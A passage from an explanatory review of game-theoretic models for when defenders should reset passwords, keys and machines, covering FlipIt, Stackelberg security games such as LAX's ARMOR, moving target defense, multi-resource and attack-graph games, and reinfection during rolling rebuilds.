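Driving the thief out by resetting a $17 password every 10 days costs $1.70 a day, or 85% of what the account is worth. At a password price of $20, the defender would do almost exactly as well by resetting every 55 days and leaving the thief in the account most of the time. Resetting every 20 days on average is worse than either, because the defender spends a good deal on resets without driving the thief out. Its benefit falls from $0.30 a day to $0.18.

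The two policies perform almost equally well in the model, so the choice between them should depend on considerations outside it. A defender should choose the fast schedule if they suspect that $2 a day understates the harm of an intrusion, and the slow one if they think that $17 understates the burden on employees. A defender who doubts that a password change is a complete reset should also choose the slow schedule, since people often choose a new password that resembles the old one.

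The assumption that both sides value the account equally matters more here than the $2 figure. The $2 divides both players' costs, so it cancels out of the ratio k0/k1, which is $17 over the price of a stolen password. The switch therefore comes at a password price of about $20, whatever the account is worth. If the account were worth $20 a day to both sides, the defender would have to reset it daily to keep the thief out, and would spend 85% of its value doing so. If it were worth $20 a day to the company but only $2 to the thief, resets every 10 days would drive the thief out and cost only 8.5% of the account's value to the company.

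### Ten thousand keys

Bowers and colleagues' other case, the company with 10,000 keys protecting its employees' documents, has this kind of imbalance. A stolen key costs the company about $200 a year but earns the thief only about $4.

A thief who takes all 10,000 keys earns $40,000 a year while the keys work, so a $10,000 attack pays for itself in three months. An observing thief attacks just after a rotation and gets the full interval, so the company must rotate its keys at least every three months to make the attack unprofitable. The limit for a blind thief is six months, and the shorter interval raises the yearly cost of rotation from $2 to $4 per key. Because both costs are trivial beside the $200 at stake, Bowers and colleagues recommend driving the thief out in this case and see no need for random timing.

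The company pays for every key it rotates, but the thief pays only once per attack, however many keys are stolen, so large key stores are at a disadvantage. With 1,000 keys, a thief would need two and a half years to recover the $10,000, and the company could wait that long between rotations. With 100,000 keys, the thief would need nine days. Doubling the number of keys halves the safe interval and doubles the number of keys to rotate each time, so the yearly cost quadruples. Dividing the keys among several stores is therefore cheaper, provided that each store takes a separate $10,000 attack to rob.

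The company could also stagger the rotations, changing a few keys every day so that each key changes every six months. Whenever the thief strikes, the stolen keys will work for another three months on average and earn $1 each, or $10,000 in all, which is what the attack cost. A thief who knows the timetable is then no better off than one who doesn't, and the company pays $2 per key instead of $4.

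Bowers and colleagues also consider moving the keys to a cloud provider, which may be better at noticing thefts. They assume that each stolen key carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of detection and that a detected thief earns nothing. A thief who takes all 10,000 keys is then caught 63% of the time. The attack takes longer to pay for itself, so the safe interval against an observing thief lengthens from three months to 248 days, which reduces the cost to $1.47 per key per year. Detection also limits the advantage of robbing a large store, because beyond about 10,000 keys the added risk of losing everything outweighs the value of each further key.

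In all these versions, the thief has to spend another $10,000 after every rotation. A thief who kept access to the key store could copy the new keys for almost nothing, and no schedule the defender could afford would then drive the thief out.

### An intruder who notices at once

In FlipIt, the observing intruder has to make a move, at full cost, to learn when the last reset took place, whereas the password thief can learn this by trying to log in. Bowers and colleagues mention this lower-cost check only as a variant of their model, but it undermines most of the benefit they calculate for random resets.

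The defender resets the $18 password every 62 days on average. In the table, the thief buys a new password every 41 days and has the account 73% of the time. A thief who tries the old password every day would notice each reset within a day, buy a replacement and have the account for all but about one day in 62. Random timing no longer helps, because this thief can detect resets without predicting them. The delayed exponential schedule fails for the same reason. Only the drop-out rate of 1/k1 still works. At that rate, access for the average gap between resets is worth no more than a new password costs, so even a thief who notices each reset immediately has no reason to buy one.

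Checking carries some risk for the intruder, since a failed login may leave a record and prompt an investigation. Bowers and colleagues also advise defenders to reveal as little as possible, for instance by not keeping logs that show when a machine was last cleaned. This may work against an intruder whose implant lies dormant for weeks, but one who reads the mail every morning will notice a reset within a day.

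*Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* also assumes that noticing a changed cryptographic key takes almost no effort compared with stealing the new one, and that the intruder sees every reset. Laszka, Johnson and Grossklags (2013), in *Mitigating Covert Compromises*, make the same assumption, but in their model an attack succeeds only after a random delay. The intruder notices each reset and can start a new attack immediately, but another reset during the delay defeats it. They find that the defender should go back to spacing resets equally.

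Every reset returns the game to the same starting point. The intruder then either attacks at once or, if attacking isn't worthwhile, never attacks. Because the defender faces the same threat after each reset, a single gap length minimizes its average losses, and mixing in longer or shorter gaps only raises them. This remains true when Laszka and colleagues add untargeted attacks, such as malware that recruits machines into a botnet, which arrive at random whatever the defender does.

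Randomizing can substantially reduce the defender's benefit. Suppose that attack times are exponentially distributed with a mean of 10 days, and that attacks take so few resources that the intruder always starts again after a reset. Suppose also that each reset reduces the defender's benefit by the equivalent of 2 days of control. The best fixed schedule is a reset every 8.2 days, which gives the defender a benefit of 0.44. The best exponential schedule has almost the same average gap, 8.1 days, but gives a benefit of only 0.31.

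Laszka and colleagues say that their result contradicts FlipIt's lesson that a defender should randomize against an intruder who observes resets. The advice conflicts because the two models have different rules. In FlipIt an attack succeeds instantly, so an intruder who can predict a reset loses no time, and the defender's only protection is to make resets unpredictable. In the later model the intruder doesn't need to predict resets, and the defender is protected by the time it takes to break in again. The better schedule therefore depends on how soon the intruder would notice a reset and how long it would need to get back in. Equal spacing is better against an intruder who would notice within hours but need weeks to return, and random spacing is better against one who checks rarely but can return almost immediately.

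### The unsolved schedule

Nobody has proved which random schedule is best against FlipIt's observing intruder. Simulations by van Dijk and colleagues show that the exponential schedule is not the best, but they do not settle whether some other schedule beats the delayed exponential, or whether any single schedule is best against every intruder strategy.

To judge a schedule, the defender has to know the intruder's best reply to it. Van Dijk and colleagues derive that reply only for a few simple schedules. For other schedules, they offer a rule called Greedy. Under this rule, after each move, the intruder works out how likely a reset is at each future moment and picks the waiting time that maximizes its average benefit up to its next move. Greedy gives the best possible reply to an exponential schedule.

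Greedy can also go wrong. Suppose each gap between resets lasts 1,000 units with 99% probability and 1 unit otherwise, and a move costs 5. An intruder who moves just after a reset should move again 1 unit later, in case the gap was short and the defender has already taken the system back. The second move costs 5 but avoids a 1% chance of losing nearly 1,000 units. Greedy skips the extra move because it ignores anything after the next move, and moving costs more than the intruder could gain in so short a wait.

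Later papers do not seem to have settled the question. In 2015, *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* listed only two versions of the game whose Nash equilibria had been fully analyzed, one in which both players move periodically and one in which the intruder sees every reset. *QFlip* (2019), which applies reinforcement learning to FlipIt, still described Greedy as the only existing adaptive strategy against general schedules with independent gaps. More recently, Jiao and colleagues returned to the periodic game, in which neither player observes anything.

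There is a limit to how much a better schedule can help a defender who wants to keep the intruder out. However the resets are spaced, an intruder who strikes at a random moment has, on average, at least half the average gap before the next one. Attacking therefore remains profitable whenever the average gap exceeds 2k1, so a defender who drives the intruder out can keep a benefit of at most 1 − k0/(2k1). When attacks cost four times as much as resets, that ceiling is 0.875, and the delayed exponential schedule already reaches 0.86. At a cost ratio of 1.5, the ceiling is 0.67, and the delayed schedule achieves about 0.60 in continuous time.

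## Announcing the reset policy first: Stackelberg models

To keep an intruder out, a defender has to continue resetting after the intruder has left, and the intruder has to expect this. Neither condition holds at the equilibrium of the periodic game, where the players choose their rates independently and the defender would slow down as soon as the attacks stopped. In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy and reveals it, and the other, the follower, then chooses a best response. The game is named after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described a market in which one firm sets its output before its rivals do.

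Pita, Jain and colleagues use a small game in *Deployed ARMOR Protection* to illustrate the advantage of committing. The leader chooses a row, the follower chooses a column, and each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Follower plays C | Follower plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays A | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

When both players choose at once, the leader plays A, because A gives it 1 more than B whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and plays C, so the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to B, the follower prefers D and the leader gets 3. Committing to a fair coin toss between A and B raises the leader's average to 3.5, because the follower still prefers D, which gives it 1 on average against 0.5 for C. If the leader raises the chance of A to just under two thirds, the follower still plays D and the leader averages almost 3.67. Above two thirds,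 the follower switches to C.

The leader would rather not keep any of these promises. Once the follower has settled on D, playing A every time would pay 4.

### A published reset rate

In FlipIt's periodic game, the defender can announce its reset rate but keep the starting point secret. The intruder then picks the attack rate that gives it the highest payoff. Theorem 5 of the FlipIt paper gives the best rate to announce, which depends on whether the intruder's move cost, k1, is above or below 4 − √12 (about 0.536) times the defender's move cost, k0.

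Above the threshold, the defender should announce a rate slightly higher than the drop-out rate of 1/(2k1). The intruder then stays away, and the defender's benefit is just under 1 − k0/(2k1).

Below it, driving the intruder out costs too much. An intruder who moves more often than the defender responds to a rate of α0 by attacking at a rate of √(α0/(2k1)). Substituting this into the defender's benefit gives

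β0 = √(α0k1/2) − k0α0

which is highest at α0 = k1/(8k0²), where it equals k1/(8k0). The threshold is the cost ratio at which the two policies give the same benefit.

| k1/k0 | Defender's benefit, rates chosen independently | Defender's benefit, rate announced first | Intruder's response to the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.06 | Attacks four times per reset |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Stays out |
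| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | Stays out |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.875 | Stays out |

In the last three rows, the defender's equilibrium rate is already at the drop-out threshold, so the announced rate is only slightly higher, but the intruder responds differently. Resetting faster in secret shortens each intrusion, but it can't discourage an intruder who doesn't know about it. If the intruder learns the rate before choosing its own, a slightly faster schedule removes its reason to attack. Van Dijk and colleagues find it counterintuitive that a player can gain by releasing information about its own strategy.

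The first row, where a reset costs 10 days of control and an attack costs 5, works differently. In equilibrium, the defender resets every 40 days and the intruder attacks every 20. With commitment, the defender announces a reset every 160 days and the intruder slows to one attack every 40. The defender's share of time in control falls from 25% to 12.5%, but its reset costs fall from 25% to about 6%, so its net payoff rises slightly. With both sides moving less often, the intruder's payoff also rises, from 0.5 to 0.75.

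With the same reset cost, the best interval drops from about 149 days to less than 11 as k1 crosses the threshold. The defender's benefit is only about 0.07 on either side, so a defender near the threshold gains little from either policy.

The defender should not announce the reset dates. If the intruder knows them, the defender must reset twice as often to keep the intruder out. The defender's benefit is then 1 − k0/k1, the same as it would get without committing first against an intruder who couldn't see the timing.

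### Guards, targets and a secret draw

Researchers developed Stackelberg security games for places with many possible targets and too few guards. The defender commits to a probability for each way of placing the guards. An attacker may watch for months, work out these probabilities and choose a target accordingly. But the defender draws a new placement at random each day, and the attacker doesn't know the result.

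Los Angeles International Airport was an early user of Stackelberg models. It handled 60 to 70 million passengers a year, and its police could not check every road into the airport and patrol every terminal. They had been alternating their checkpoints, so a checkpoint used one day was closed the next. In August 2007 they began choosing checkpoints with a program called ARMOR, and in November they extended it to dog patrols.

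Pita and colleagues give an example with three roads and two checkpoints, in which roads A and B lead to valuable targets and road C does not. The program might cover A and B together with 70% probability, A and C with 15%, and B and C with 15%. An attacker who knows these probabilities still faces an 85% chance of a checkpoint on each of roads A and B. Road C has a checkpoint only 30% of the time, but there is less to attack there.

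The probabilities depend on estimates of what each side would gain or lose on each road. Pita and colleagues consider the chance that a checkpoint catches the attacker, which is lower in heavy traffic, and the damage a successful attack would do. The game is not zero-sum, because an attacker may value the publicity even if the police catch him.

The police also don't know what type of attacker to expect, so ARMOR uses separate payoffs for each type and assigns each a probability, such as 20% for a well-financed group and 80% for an amateur. The program works out how each type would respond to a policy and averages the results for the police using these probabilities. It then looks for the policy with the highest average. For the dog patrols, this meant comparing mixtures of 784 possible placements against four types of attacker, which took less than 80 seconds.

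A defender unsure of k1 can choose a reset rate in the same way. Say a reset costs 1 day of control, and the intruder is either an amateur with a move cost of 20 days or a professional with a move cost of 5 days. Announcing a reset every 40 days, or slightly more often, keeps out only the amateur. The defender's benefit is then about 0.98 against an amateur and 0.23 against a professional. Announcing a reset every 10 days keeps out both and gives a benefit of 0.90. The shorter interval is better if the chance that the intruder is a professional is above 10%.

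There is little evidence of how well ARMOR worked in practice. In one simulated comparison, three dog teams that ARMOR placed scored 1.37, while six teams that went to terminals with equal probability scored −1.47. But the scoring used the same payoff estimates that ARMOR had used to choose its policy, so the comparison doesn't test whether those estimates were right. Police made several arrests at the checkpoints, typically of people bringing weapons in by car. Pita and colleagues caution that this was not a controlled experiment and that the schedule may not have led to the arrests. They also found that the best checkpoint policy hardly changed as the probability of one attacker type rose from 10% to 90%. In that test, which had two attacker types, the police therefore needed only a rough estimate of how likely each type was.

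### Changing the system at each reset

An airport attack is over soon after it begins, so ARMOR can treat every day as a new game. An intruder can stay in a computer system, so the defender has to decide when to act as well as where. *Optimal Timing of Moving Target Defense* (Li and Zheng, 2019) combines the two decisions. In a moving target defense, the defender keeps changing a system's configuration, such as its network addresses, operating system version or memory layout, so an intruder's knowledge goes out of date. In the paper's model, each change also removes the intruder, which makes it a reset. The defender can also clean the system, at a cost, without changing its configuration.

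The defender announces a policy with two parts. For each configuration, it specifies the probabilities of moving to each possible next one and the length of the period that follows. The intruder notices every change at once, guesses the new configuration and attacks it. A wrong guess gains nothing. After a right guess, the attack takes a random time to succeed, and the intruder then has control until the next change. If the system was in configuration i, an intruder who guesses j can expect to have control for

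p_ij × E[max(τ_i − a_j, 0)]

where p_ij is the probability of a move from i to j, τ_i is the length of the period, a_j is the time an attack on j takes, and E denotes an average. The intruder picks the j that makes this largest. The defender chooses the policy that minimizes its average losses from intrusions and moves, and Li and Zheng give an algorithm that comes close to the best one.

The effect is easy to calculate when all configurations are equally hard to attack and all moves carry the same penalty. In the earlier example, attacks take 10 days on average and each reset uses up the equivalent of 2 days of control. With a single configuration, the best schedule was a reset every 8.2 days, for a benefit of 0.44. If the defender instead picks one of four configurations at random at each reset, the best interval is about 30 days and the benefit rises to 0.76. The intruder guesses right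 only a quarter of the time, so the defender can reset less often and still reduce the intruder's share of the time from 32% to 17%.

The length of each period is fixed, and the intruder knows it. As in Laszka and colleagues' model, this doesn't hurt the defender, because the intruder needs time to break in again. The defender randomizes the configuration instead of the timing.

Li and Zheng tested their policy in simulations with 5 to 30 configurations, against two simpler policies that used a single period length. All three policies did better with more configurations, and theirs improved fastest. One of the simpler policies did almost as well when moves between configurations had similar costs, so the gain from their policy depends on how much these costs vary. Li and Zheng drew the costs at random rather than measuring them in a real system.

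In a follow-up, *Spatial-Temporal Moving Target Defense* (2020), Li, Shen and Zheng add several types of intruder with different skills and, as in ARMOR, a probability for each. They argue that announcing the policy makes no difference, because a persistent intruder would eventually learn it by probing. They also assume that the intruder always learns the previous configuration, even after a failed attack, which they describe as the worst case for the defender.

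Other assumptions also favor the defender. The defender knows how long each kind of attack tends to take, and the intruder makes only one guess per period. In a 30-day period, an intruder who realized that the first guess was wrong could try another configuration. Tulane University's *A Moving Target Defense Game with Random Searching Time*, a playable game partly based on FlipIt, drops the one-guess limit. The computer plays an intruder who keeps searching until it finds the current state or the defender moves again.

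In both of Li and Zheng's models, the intruder's payoff also includes no penalty for attacking, so no reset rate can drive the intruder out, and announcing the policy doesn't deter it, unlike in Theorem 5. Assuming that the intruder knows the policy is mainly a precaution, so that the defense doesn't depend on secrecy.

### Being seen and believed

The benefits in Theorem 5 require the intruder to know the defender's reset rate and believe that it will last. If resets cost no more than attacks, the defender loses almost nothing when the intruder ignores the announcement, because the defender would have reset at nearly the same rate without making one. Both players are then back at the equilibrium.

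A defender whose resets cost more takes a bigger risk. If a reset costs 20 days of control and an attack costs 15, a credible promise to reset every 30 days keeps the intruder out and gives the defender a benefit of 1/3. But if the intruder doesn't believe the promise and attacks every 40 days, as it would at equilibrium, it controls the system 37.5% of the time. The resets still use up two thirds of the system's value, so the defender's benefit is about −0.04, which is worse than the 0 it would get by abandoning the system.

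An intruder with a stolen password can check the announced reset policy by seeing how long the password keeps working, but one still deciding whether to attack may have only the defender's word. An announcement that nobody can check shouldn't persuade anyone, since every defender would like to seem quick to reset.

Even a sincere defender will be tempted to stop the resets. In the example with k0 = 1 and k1 = 1.5, stopping would raise the defender's benefit from about 2/3 to 1 for as long as the intruder stayed away. The resets also look useless, because when deterrence works perfectly, a manager who counts the intrusions they have ended will find none, the same count as if no intruder had ever been interested.

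In many repeated dealings, people keep their promises because they would quickly suffer for breaking them. This pressure is weak for a defender who announces a reset policy. Skipping resets saves money in the next budget, while the intruder returns unnoticed and the damage may stay hidden for years. An intruder who understands this has reason to doubt the promise from the start.

ARMOR's designers faced a milder version of the problem. They let officers require or forbid particular checkpoints, since the police might have intelligence the program lacked. But frequent overrides would replace the calculated policy with a different one. The program therefore warns officers when they force a very unlikely placement or forbid a very likely one, and leaves the decision to them.

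### Making expiry compulsory

A stronger remedy is to make credentials expire on a set date. Skipping a reset then causes an outage, so the defender no longer saves anything by putting it off.

Websites already operate under such a rule. A site proves its identity to browsers with a TLS certificate, which links its name to a cryptographic key. Someone who steals the matching private key may be able to impersonate the site as long as browsers accept the certificate. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum (2025), where certificate issuers and browser makers set the rules for public certificates, voted to cut the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 47. Helme's *shorter certificates are coming* gives the timetable, which determines how many certificates a site needs each year.

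| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime | Certificates needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before March 15, 2026 | 398 days | 0.9 |
| From March 15, 2026 | 200 days | 1.8 |
| From March 15, 2027 | 100 days | 3.7 |
| From March 15, 2029 | 47 days | 7.8 |

The first reduction took effect on schedule, as Hicks, in *47-Day TLS Certificates*, confirms, so the current limit is 200 days.

The rule meets both conditions for a useful commitment. Intruders can observe it, because anyone who visits a site can read the start and end dates on its certificate. They can also believe it, because the site's owner doesn't control the enforcement. Most major browsers already flag sites whose certificates break the new limit as insecure, or soon will, according to Stanford University IT's *Certificates limited to 199-day expirations*. A single company also can't relax the limit when its budget is tight. The measure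 passed with the support of 25 of the 30 certificate issuers that cast votes, according to *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC-081v3* (Zacharopoulos, 2025).

DigiCert, one of the issuers, says the change is meant to shorten the time a compromised key is useful. In FlipIt's terms, it could also deter theft. The thief can see the dates, so the relevant drop-out interval is k1, not 2k1. If a stolen key is worth $100 a day, a thief who takes it just after issue can make up to $39,800 under the old limit and $4,700 under the final one. Any theft that costs between those amounts is no longer worthwhile.

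This calculation assumes that the site changes its key whenever it renews its certificate. The limit applies to the certificate, and a site can request a new one for the same key. If it does, the renewal isn't a reset, because a thief with a copy of the key can keep using it.

A company can apply the same idea to its internal systems by issuing passwords, access tokens and virtual machines that expire automatically. Outsiders won't enforce these limits, so the company also has to restrict who can extend them. If the manager who pays for the resets can also grant extensions, that manager will again be tempted to skip resets.

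## Dividing resets among many machines and accounts

The models so far mostly treat a system as one unit that the defender can take back with a single reset. A real company has thousands of machines and accounts, and too few staff to reset them all at the ideal rate. It has to decide which ones to reset, how often, and whether to reset them together or at different times.

### All of them or any one

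*FlipThem*, by Laszka, Horvath and colleagues, extends FlipIt to several resources under two rules. Under the first, the intruder controls the system only while holding every resource, as when a key is split among three servers. Under the second, a single resource is enough, as when any of three administrators' passwords opens the same database.

Suppose an intruder holds each of three machines 40% of the time, independently of the others. It holds all three at once only 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of the time. All three are clean 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6% of the time, so the intruder holds at least one the other 78.4%. Leslie, Sherfield and Smart later added threshold versions, in which the intruder benefits once it holds more than a set number of resources. If that number is one, the intruder benefits 35.2% of the time, when it holds at least two of the three machines.

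The rule also determines whether the defender should reset the machines together. Suppose each player moves on each of three machines once every 10 days on average, at exponentially distributed intervals, so that each player controls any given machine half the time. Either player can move on the machines separately or all at once. The formulas in *FlipThem* then give the share of time the intruder controls the whole system.

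| Intruder attacks | Defender resets | Intruder needs all three | Intruder needs any one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | Separately | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Separately | Together | 25% | 75% |
| Together | Separately | 25% | 75% |
| Together | Together | 50% | 50% |

Every row has the same number of resets. If the intruder needs all three machines, any single reset breaks its control, so three resets on different days can interrupt it three times, but three on the same day can interrupt it only once. If it needs just one machine, the system is safe only while all three are clean, which happens more often when the defender resets them together.

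Laszka and colleagues advise defenders to replace keys at separate times if the intruder needs all of them, and at the same time if it needs only one. When some keys cost far more to replace than others, they recommend keeping the dates aligned but replacing the expensive keys less often. In their model, every reset costs the full price, even when several happen at once. In practice, one maintenance window may cost less than three, which is another reason to reset keys together.

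Equally spaced resets still work well against a blind intruder. In one example where the intruder needed both of two resources, its best attack earned a benefit of 0.265 against exponential resets and 0.047 against periodic resets at the same rates. Laszka and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium by letting each player in turn switch to its best response. In most runs the strategies cycled without settling. There may be no equilibrium, though the failed search doesn't prove this.

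### Which machines to give up

*FlipThem* does not limit how many resets a defender can make, but each one lowers the defender's payoff. In *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources*, Zhang, Zheng and Shroff limit how many resets the defender can make each month and how many machines the intruder can work on at once. The other rules resemble those of *Mitigating Covert Compromises*, in which attacks take time to succeed and the intruder sees every reset.

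As in that model, the intruder should attack either right after a reset or not at all, and the defender does best with equal spacing. But an intruder with a limited budget may have to skip some intervals. If the resets are evenly spaced, every interval offers the same profit, so the intruder can attack each one with the same fixed probability. If a long gap usually follows a short one, the intruder has a reason to attack more often when a long gap is likely.

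A reset forces the intruder to break in again, so what it gains the defender is the time the next attack takes. If the intruder is certain to attack again, one reset is worth

value per day × days an attack takes − cost of the reset

The defender should rank its machines by this figure and start at the top. Consider a company with three systems and invented costs:

| System | Loss per day of intrusion | Time to break in | Cost of a reset | Net gain per reset |
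|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login server | $1,000 | 10 days | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| Mail server | $2,000 | 2 days | $500 | $3,500 |
| Test machine | $100 | 3 days | $400 | −$100 |

The mail server is worth twice as much per day as the login server, but it ranks lower because the intruder can return to it in two days. The test machine isn't worth resetting.

Suppose the intruder can work on all three systems at once, and an attack on the login server costs it $5,000. The intruder then needs 10 days to break in and another 5 days inside to recover the expense, so resets every 15 days are enough to remove its profit. A company that can manage only one reset every 20 days should use every reset on the login server. The intruder is then inside that server half the time and keeps the other two systems permanently.

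With one reset every 10 days, the company can reset the login server every 15 days and the mail server every 30. At equilibrium, the intruder attacks the login server after 55% of its resets and is inside it 18% of the time. The intruder is inside the mail server 93% of the time, because each 30-day reset keeps it out for only 2 days. If the company announced a slightly shorter interval for the login server, the intruder would have no reason to attack that server.

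The best division of resets is different when the intruder has a small budget. Zhang and colleagues tested a case with five machines that differed only in value and a defender whose budget was barely enough to keep the intruder out of the most valuable one. When the intruder could attack very little at a time, the best announced policy covered all five machines and reset the valuable ones more often. When the intruder could attack more, the best policy abandoned the least valuable machines and concentrated on the rest.

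Without an announcement, the model may have more than one equilibrium. In another of their examples, two machines are each worth 1 per unit of time. In one equilibrium, the defender divides the resets evenly, at a cost of about 1.02 per unit of time. In others, the defender resets only one machine, and the cost is between 1.13 and 1.17. Even in these worse equilibria, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

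The ranking also requires figures that defenders rarely have, especially how long an attack takes. It treats the machines as independent, so that controlling the test machine doesn't help the intruder attack the login server. Zhang and colleagues call this a first approximation.

### Cutting the rope

Intruders often reach a valuable system through less valuable ones. In *An Introduction to Robot System Cybersecurity*, Zhu, Rass and colleagues (2021) describe a short route through the MiR100, a transport robot. Its Wi-Fi hotspot had a default password, and anyone who joined could reach the robot's internal network, including the controller that stops the robot when its laser scanners detect an obstacle. The controller also had a default password, so an intruder could load a program that ignored the scanners. The manufacturer has since fixed the flaw.

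An attack graph maps all the known routes of this kind. Each node is a machine or a weakness, and each arrow is a step the intruder can take between nodes. In 2019 Rass, König and Panaousis turned such a graph into a game called Cut-The-Rope. Kouam and Rass (2026) summarize the original rules in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*. The intruder picks one path to a target and advances along it while the defender is away, leaving a backdoor at every node. The defender returns from time to time and inspects one node. If it has a backdoor, the defender removes it and the intruder falls back to the node just before it on the path. The defender loses when the intruder reaches the target.

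Consider a path from an employee's laptop to a file server, then to an administrator's workstation and finally to a store of keys. The intruder takes two steps a day on average and the defender visits once a day on average, both at exponentially distributed intervals. The next event is therefore an intruder's step with probability 2/3 and a visit with probability 1/3. The chance that the intruder takes at least n steps before the next visit is

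(2/3)^n

From the laptop, the intruder needs three steps, so it reaches the keys before the next visit 30% of the time.

An intruder who can always get back onto the laptop takes 1.5 days on average to reach the keys if the defender never visits. Cleaning the workstation at every visit raises the average to 1.75 days, and cleaning the file server instead raises it to about 2.4 days. The file server is the better choice because the intruder has to pass through it early, so cleaning it sends even an intruder who has reached the workstation back to the laptop.

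If the defender visited four times a day instead of once, the intruder's average time to reach the keys would rise to 6.5 days. Keeping one visit a day but adding two steps to the path, such as two more logins between the laptop and the keys, would raise the average slightly above that. In either case the intruder eventually reaches the keys, because each visit leaves it on the laptop, able to try again.

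### Intruders who choose their route

In the original game, the intruder commits to a path before starting. Kouam and Rass let the intruder choose each step along the way, using what it has learned about the defenses. They model this as a Markov decision process, a standard way to represent a series of choices with partly random results.

The defender now places detectors on a fixed number of nodes instead of inspecting one node per visit. Each detector automatically triggers a repair when an intruder passes. The defender tries to minimize the chance that the intruder reaches a target before the next visit. Because it doesn't know where the intruder is, it treats every node except the targets as an equally likely starting point.

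This favors nodes close to the target. An intruder who is equally likely to start on the laptop, the file server or the workstation has a 47% chance of reaching the key store before the next visit. A detector on the workstation cuts that chance to zero, while one on the file server cuts it only to 22%, because an intruder who starts on the workstation is already past it.

Kouam and Rass solve the game under three assumptions about what the intruder knows:

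| Assumption | What the intruder knows | How the defender responds |
|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg | Exactly where the detectors are | Minimizes the intruder's best possible chance |
| Blind | Nothing, so it treats every placement as equally likely | Works out the intruder's route and guards it |
| Belief-based | Has a possibly mistaken idea of where the detectors are | Minimizes the average chance over the beliefs the intruder may hold |

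The blind case favors the defender, who can predict the intruder's route without the intruder anticipating this. In the belief-based case, the defender may have planted misleading clues. Kouam and Rass illustrate the possible gain with one detector and two equally short routes, each of which works 80% of the time when unguarded. An intruder who can see the detector takes the other route. If the clues suggest that the detector is on one route when it is actually on the other, the intruder runs into it. Kouam and Rass prove that the belief-based placement does at least as well on average as the Stackelberg one, provided the clues produce the range of beliefs the defender intended.

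They tested the placements on attack graphs of three systems: MARA, a modular robot arm (9 nodes); the MiR100 (16 nodes); and Unguard, a social media application that the software company Dynatrace built with deliberate security holes (33 nodes). For comparison, they also tried guarding the shortest route and placing the detectors at random.

| Network | Defense with five detectors | Intruder's chance of reaching a target |
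|---|---|---|
| MiR100 | Best placement | 2.5% |
| MiR100 | Shortest route | 16.7% |
| Unguard | Best placement | 9% |
| Unguard | Shortest route | 27.5% |

On the MiR100, the best placement was the same under all three assumptions. Few attack routes lead to the robot's targets, and most pass through a handful of nodes, so an intruder who knows where the detectors are can do little to avoid them. Unguard has four largely separate lines of attack that no single node can block, and its best placement depended on what the intruder knew. Guarding the shortest route worked badly because the intruder switched to a parallel one. Guarding a database on two of the four lines worked better. On MARA, too, the best placements beat both simpler methods and favored nodes near the targets.

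These percentages are probably too low for a real network. Kouam and Rass assume that a detector never misses, though they acknowledge that real ones may. If the detector on the workstation missed one intruder in five, the chance of losing the keys would be 9% instead of zero. Kouam and Rass also treat a target as an ordinary node if it leads to another target, so an intruder who reached it and stopped there would not count as successful.

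### Routes missing from the map

A placement can only be as good as the attack graph it is based on. Kouam and Rass drew the graph for Unguard with Cybersecurity AI, a tool whose automated agents look for vulnerabilities and try to exploit them. They note that agents with different abilities produce different graphs, and they used the graph from one agent. The 9% is therefore the intruder's chance if the intruder knows only the routes this agent found.

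A single missing route can invalidate the calculation. Suppose the company in the earlier example has forgotten a backup server that connects the laptop directly to the key store. It puts its detector on the workstation and calculates that the keys are safe, but an intruder on the laptop can reach them through the backup server in two steps, with a 44% chance of success. The known route offers only a 30% chance, so an intruder who had found both would have avoided the workstation even without the detector.

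### Reinfection during a rolling rebuild

Companies often rebuild machines one after another so that most of them stay in service. If the machines can infect each other, those not yet rebuilt can reinfect those that have been. Neither *FlipThem* nor the limited-budget model includes this reinfection. Ostrovsky and Yung saw the danger in 1991 and had to assume that recovery keeps pace with infection.

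Suppose an intruder has infected ten machines and the defender rebuilds one a day. Each infected machine has a 1% chance per day of reinfecting any given clean one. After the first rebuild, nine infected machines can reinfect one clean machine. The next day eight can reinfect two, then seven can reinfect three, and so on. By the time the defender rebuilds the last machine, there have been 165 opportunities for reinfection. The chance that all of them fail is 0.99^165, or 19%, so the defender fails to remove the intruder about four times out of five.

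| How the defender rebuilds | Opportunities for reinfection | Chance that all machines end up clean |
|---|---|---|
| Ten machines, one a day | 165 | 19% |
| Ten machines, five a day | 25 | 78% |
| Ten machines, all at once | 0 | 100% |
| Twenty machines, one a day | 1,330 | Less than 0.001% |

The last column assumes that each rebuild fully cleans its machine and that nobody breaks in from outside. Doubling the number of machines multiplies the opportunities by eight, because there are more machines on both sides and the campaign lasts longer. A defender who can't rebuild everything at once can keep the rebuilt machines disconnected from the old ones until the last rebuild, but the company then has to do without some of its machines for a while or run two separate networks.

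Staggering resets is advised when the intruder needs every machine, but this advice is weaker if the intruder can use one machine to reinfect another. If a key is split among three servers that share an administrator's password, an intruder on two of them may retake the third within minutes of its reset. Staggering works only if breaking into each server takes a separate effort.

It also changes which machines are worth resetting. In the example with three systems, the company abandoned its test machine because a reset cost more than it saved. Suppose an intruder on the test machine can break into the login server in one day instead of ten. Resetting the login server alone, previously the most worthwhile reset on the list, then costs $2,000 and saves only $1,000. Resetting both machines together costs $2,400 and saves $10,000 on the login server and $300 on the test machine, because the intruder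 has to start again from outside.

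## Adjusting resets to evidence of compromise

Most of the schedules described so far ignore alarms. Many companies run intrusion detection software, and its alerts carry some information even if it misses many intruders and often raises false alarms. A defender can use the alerts to keep a running estimate, which researchers call a belief, of the probability that a system is compromised. The defender then resets the system when the belief is high enough, regardless of the date.

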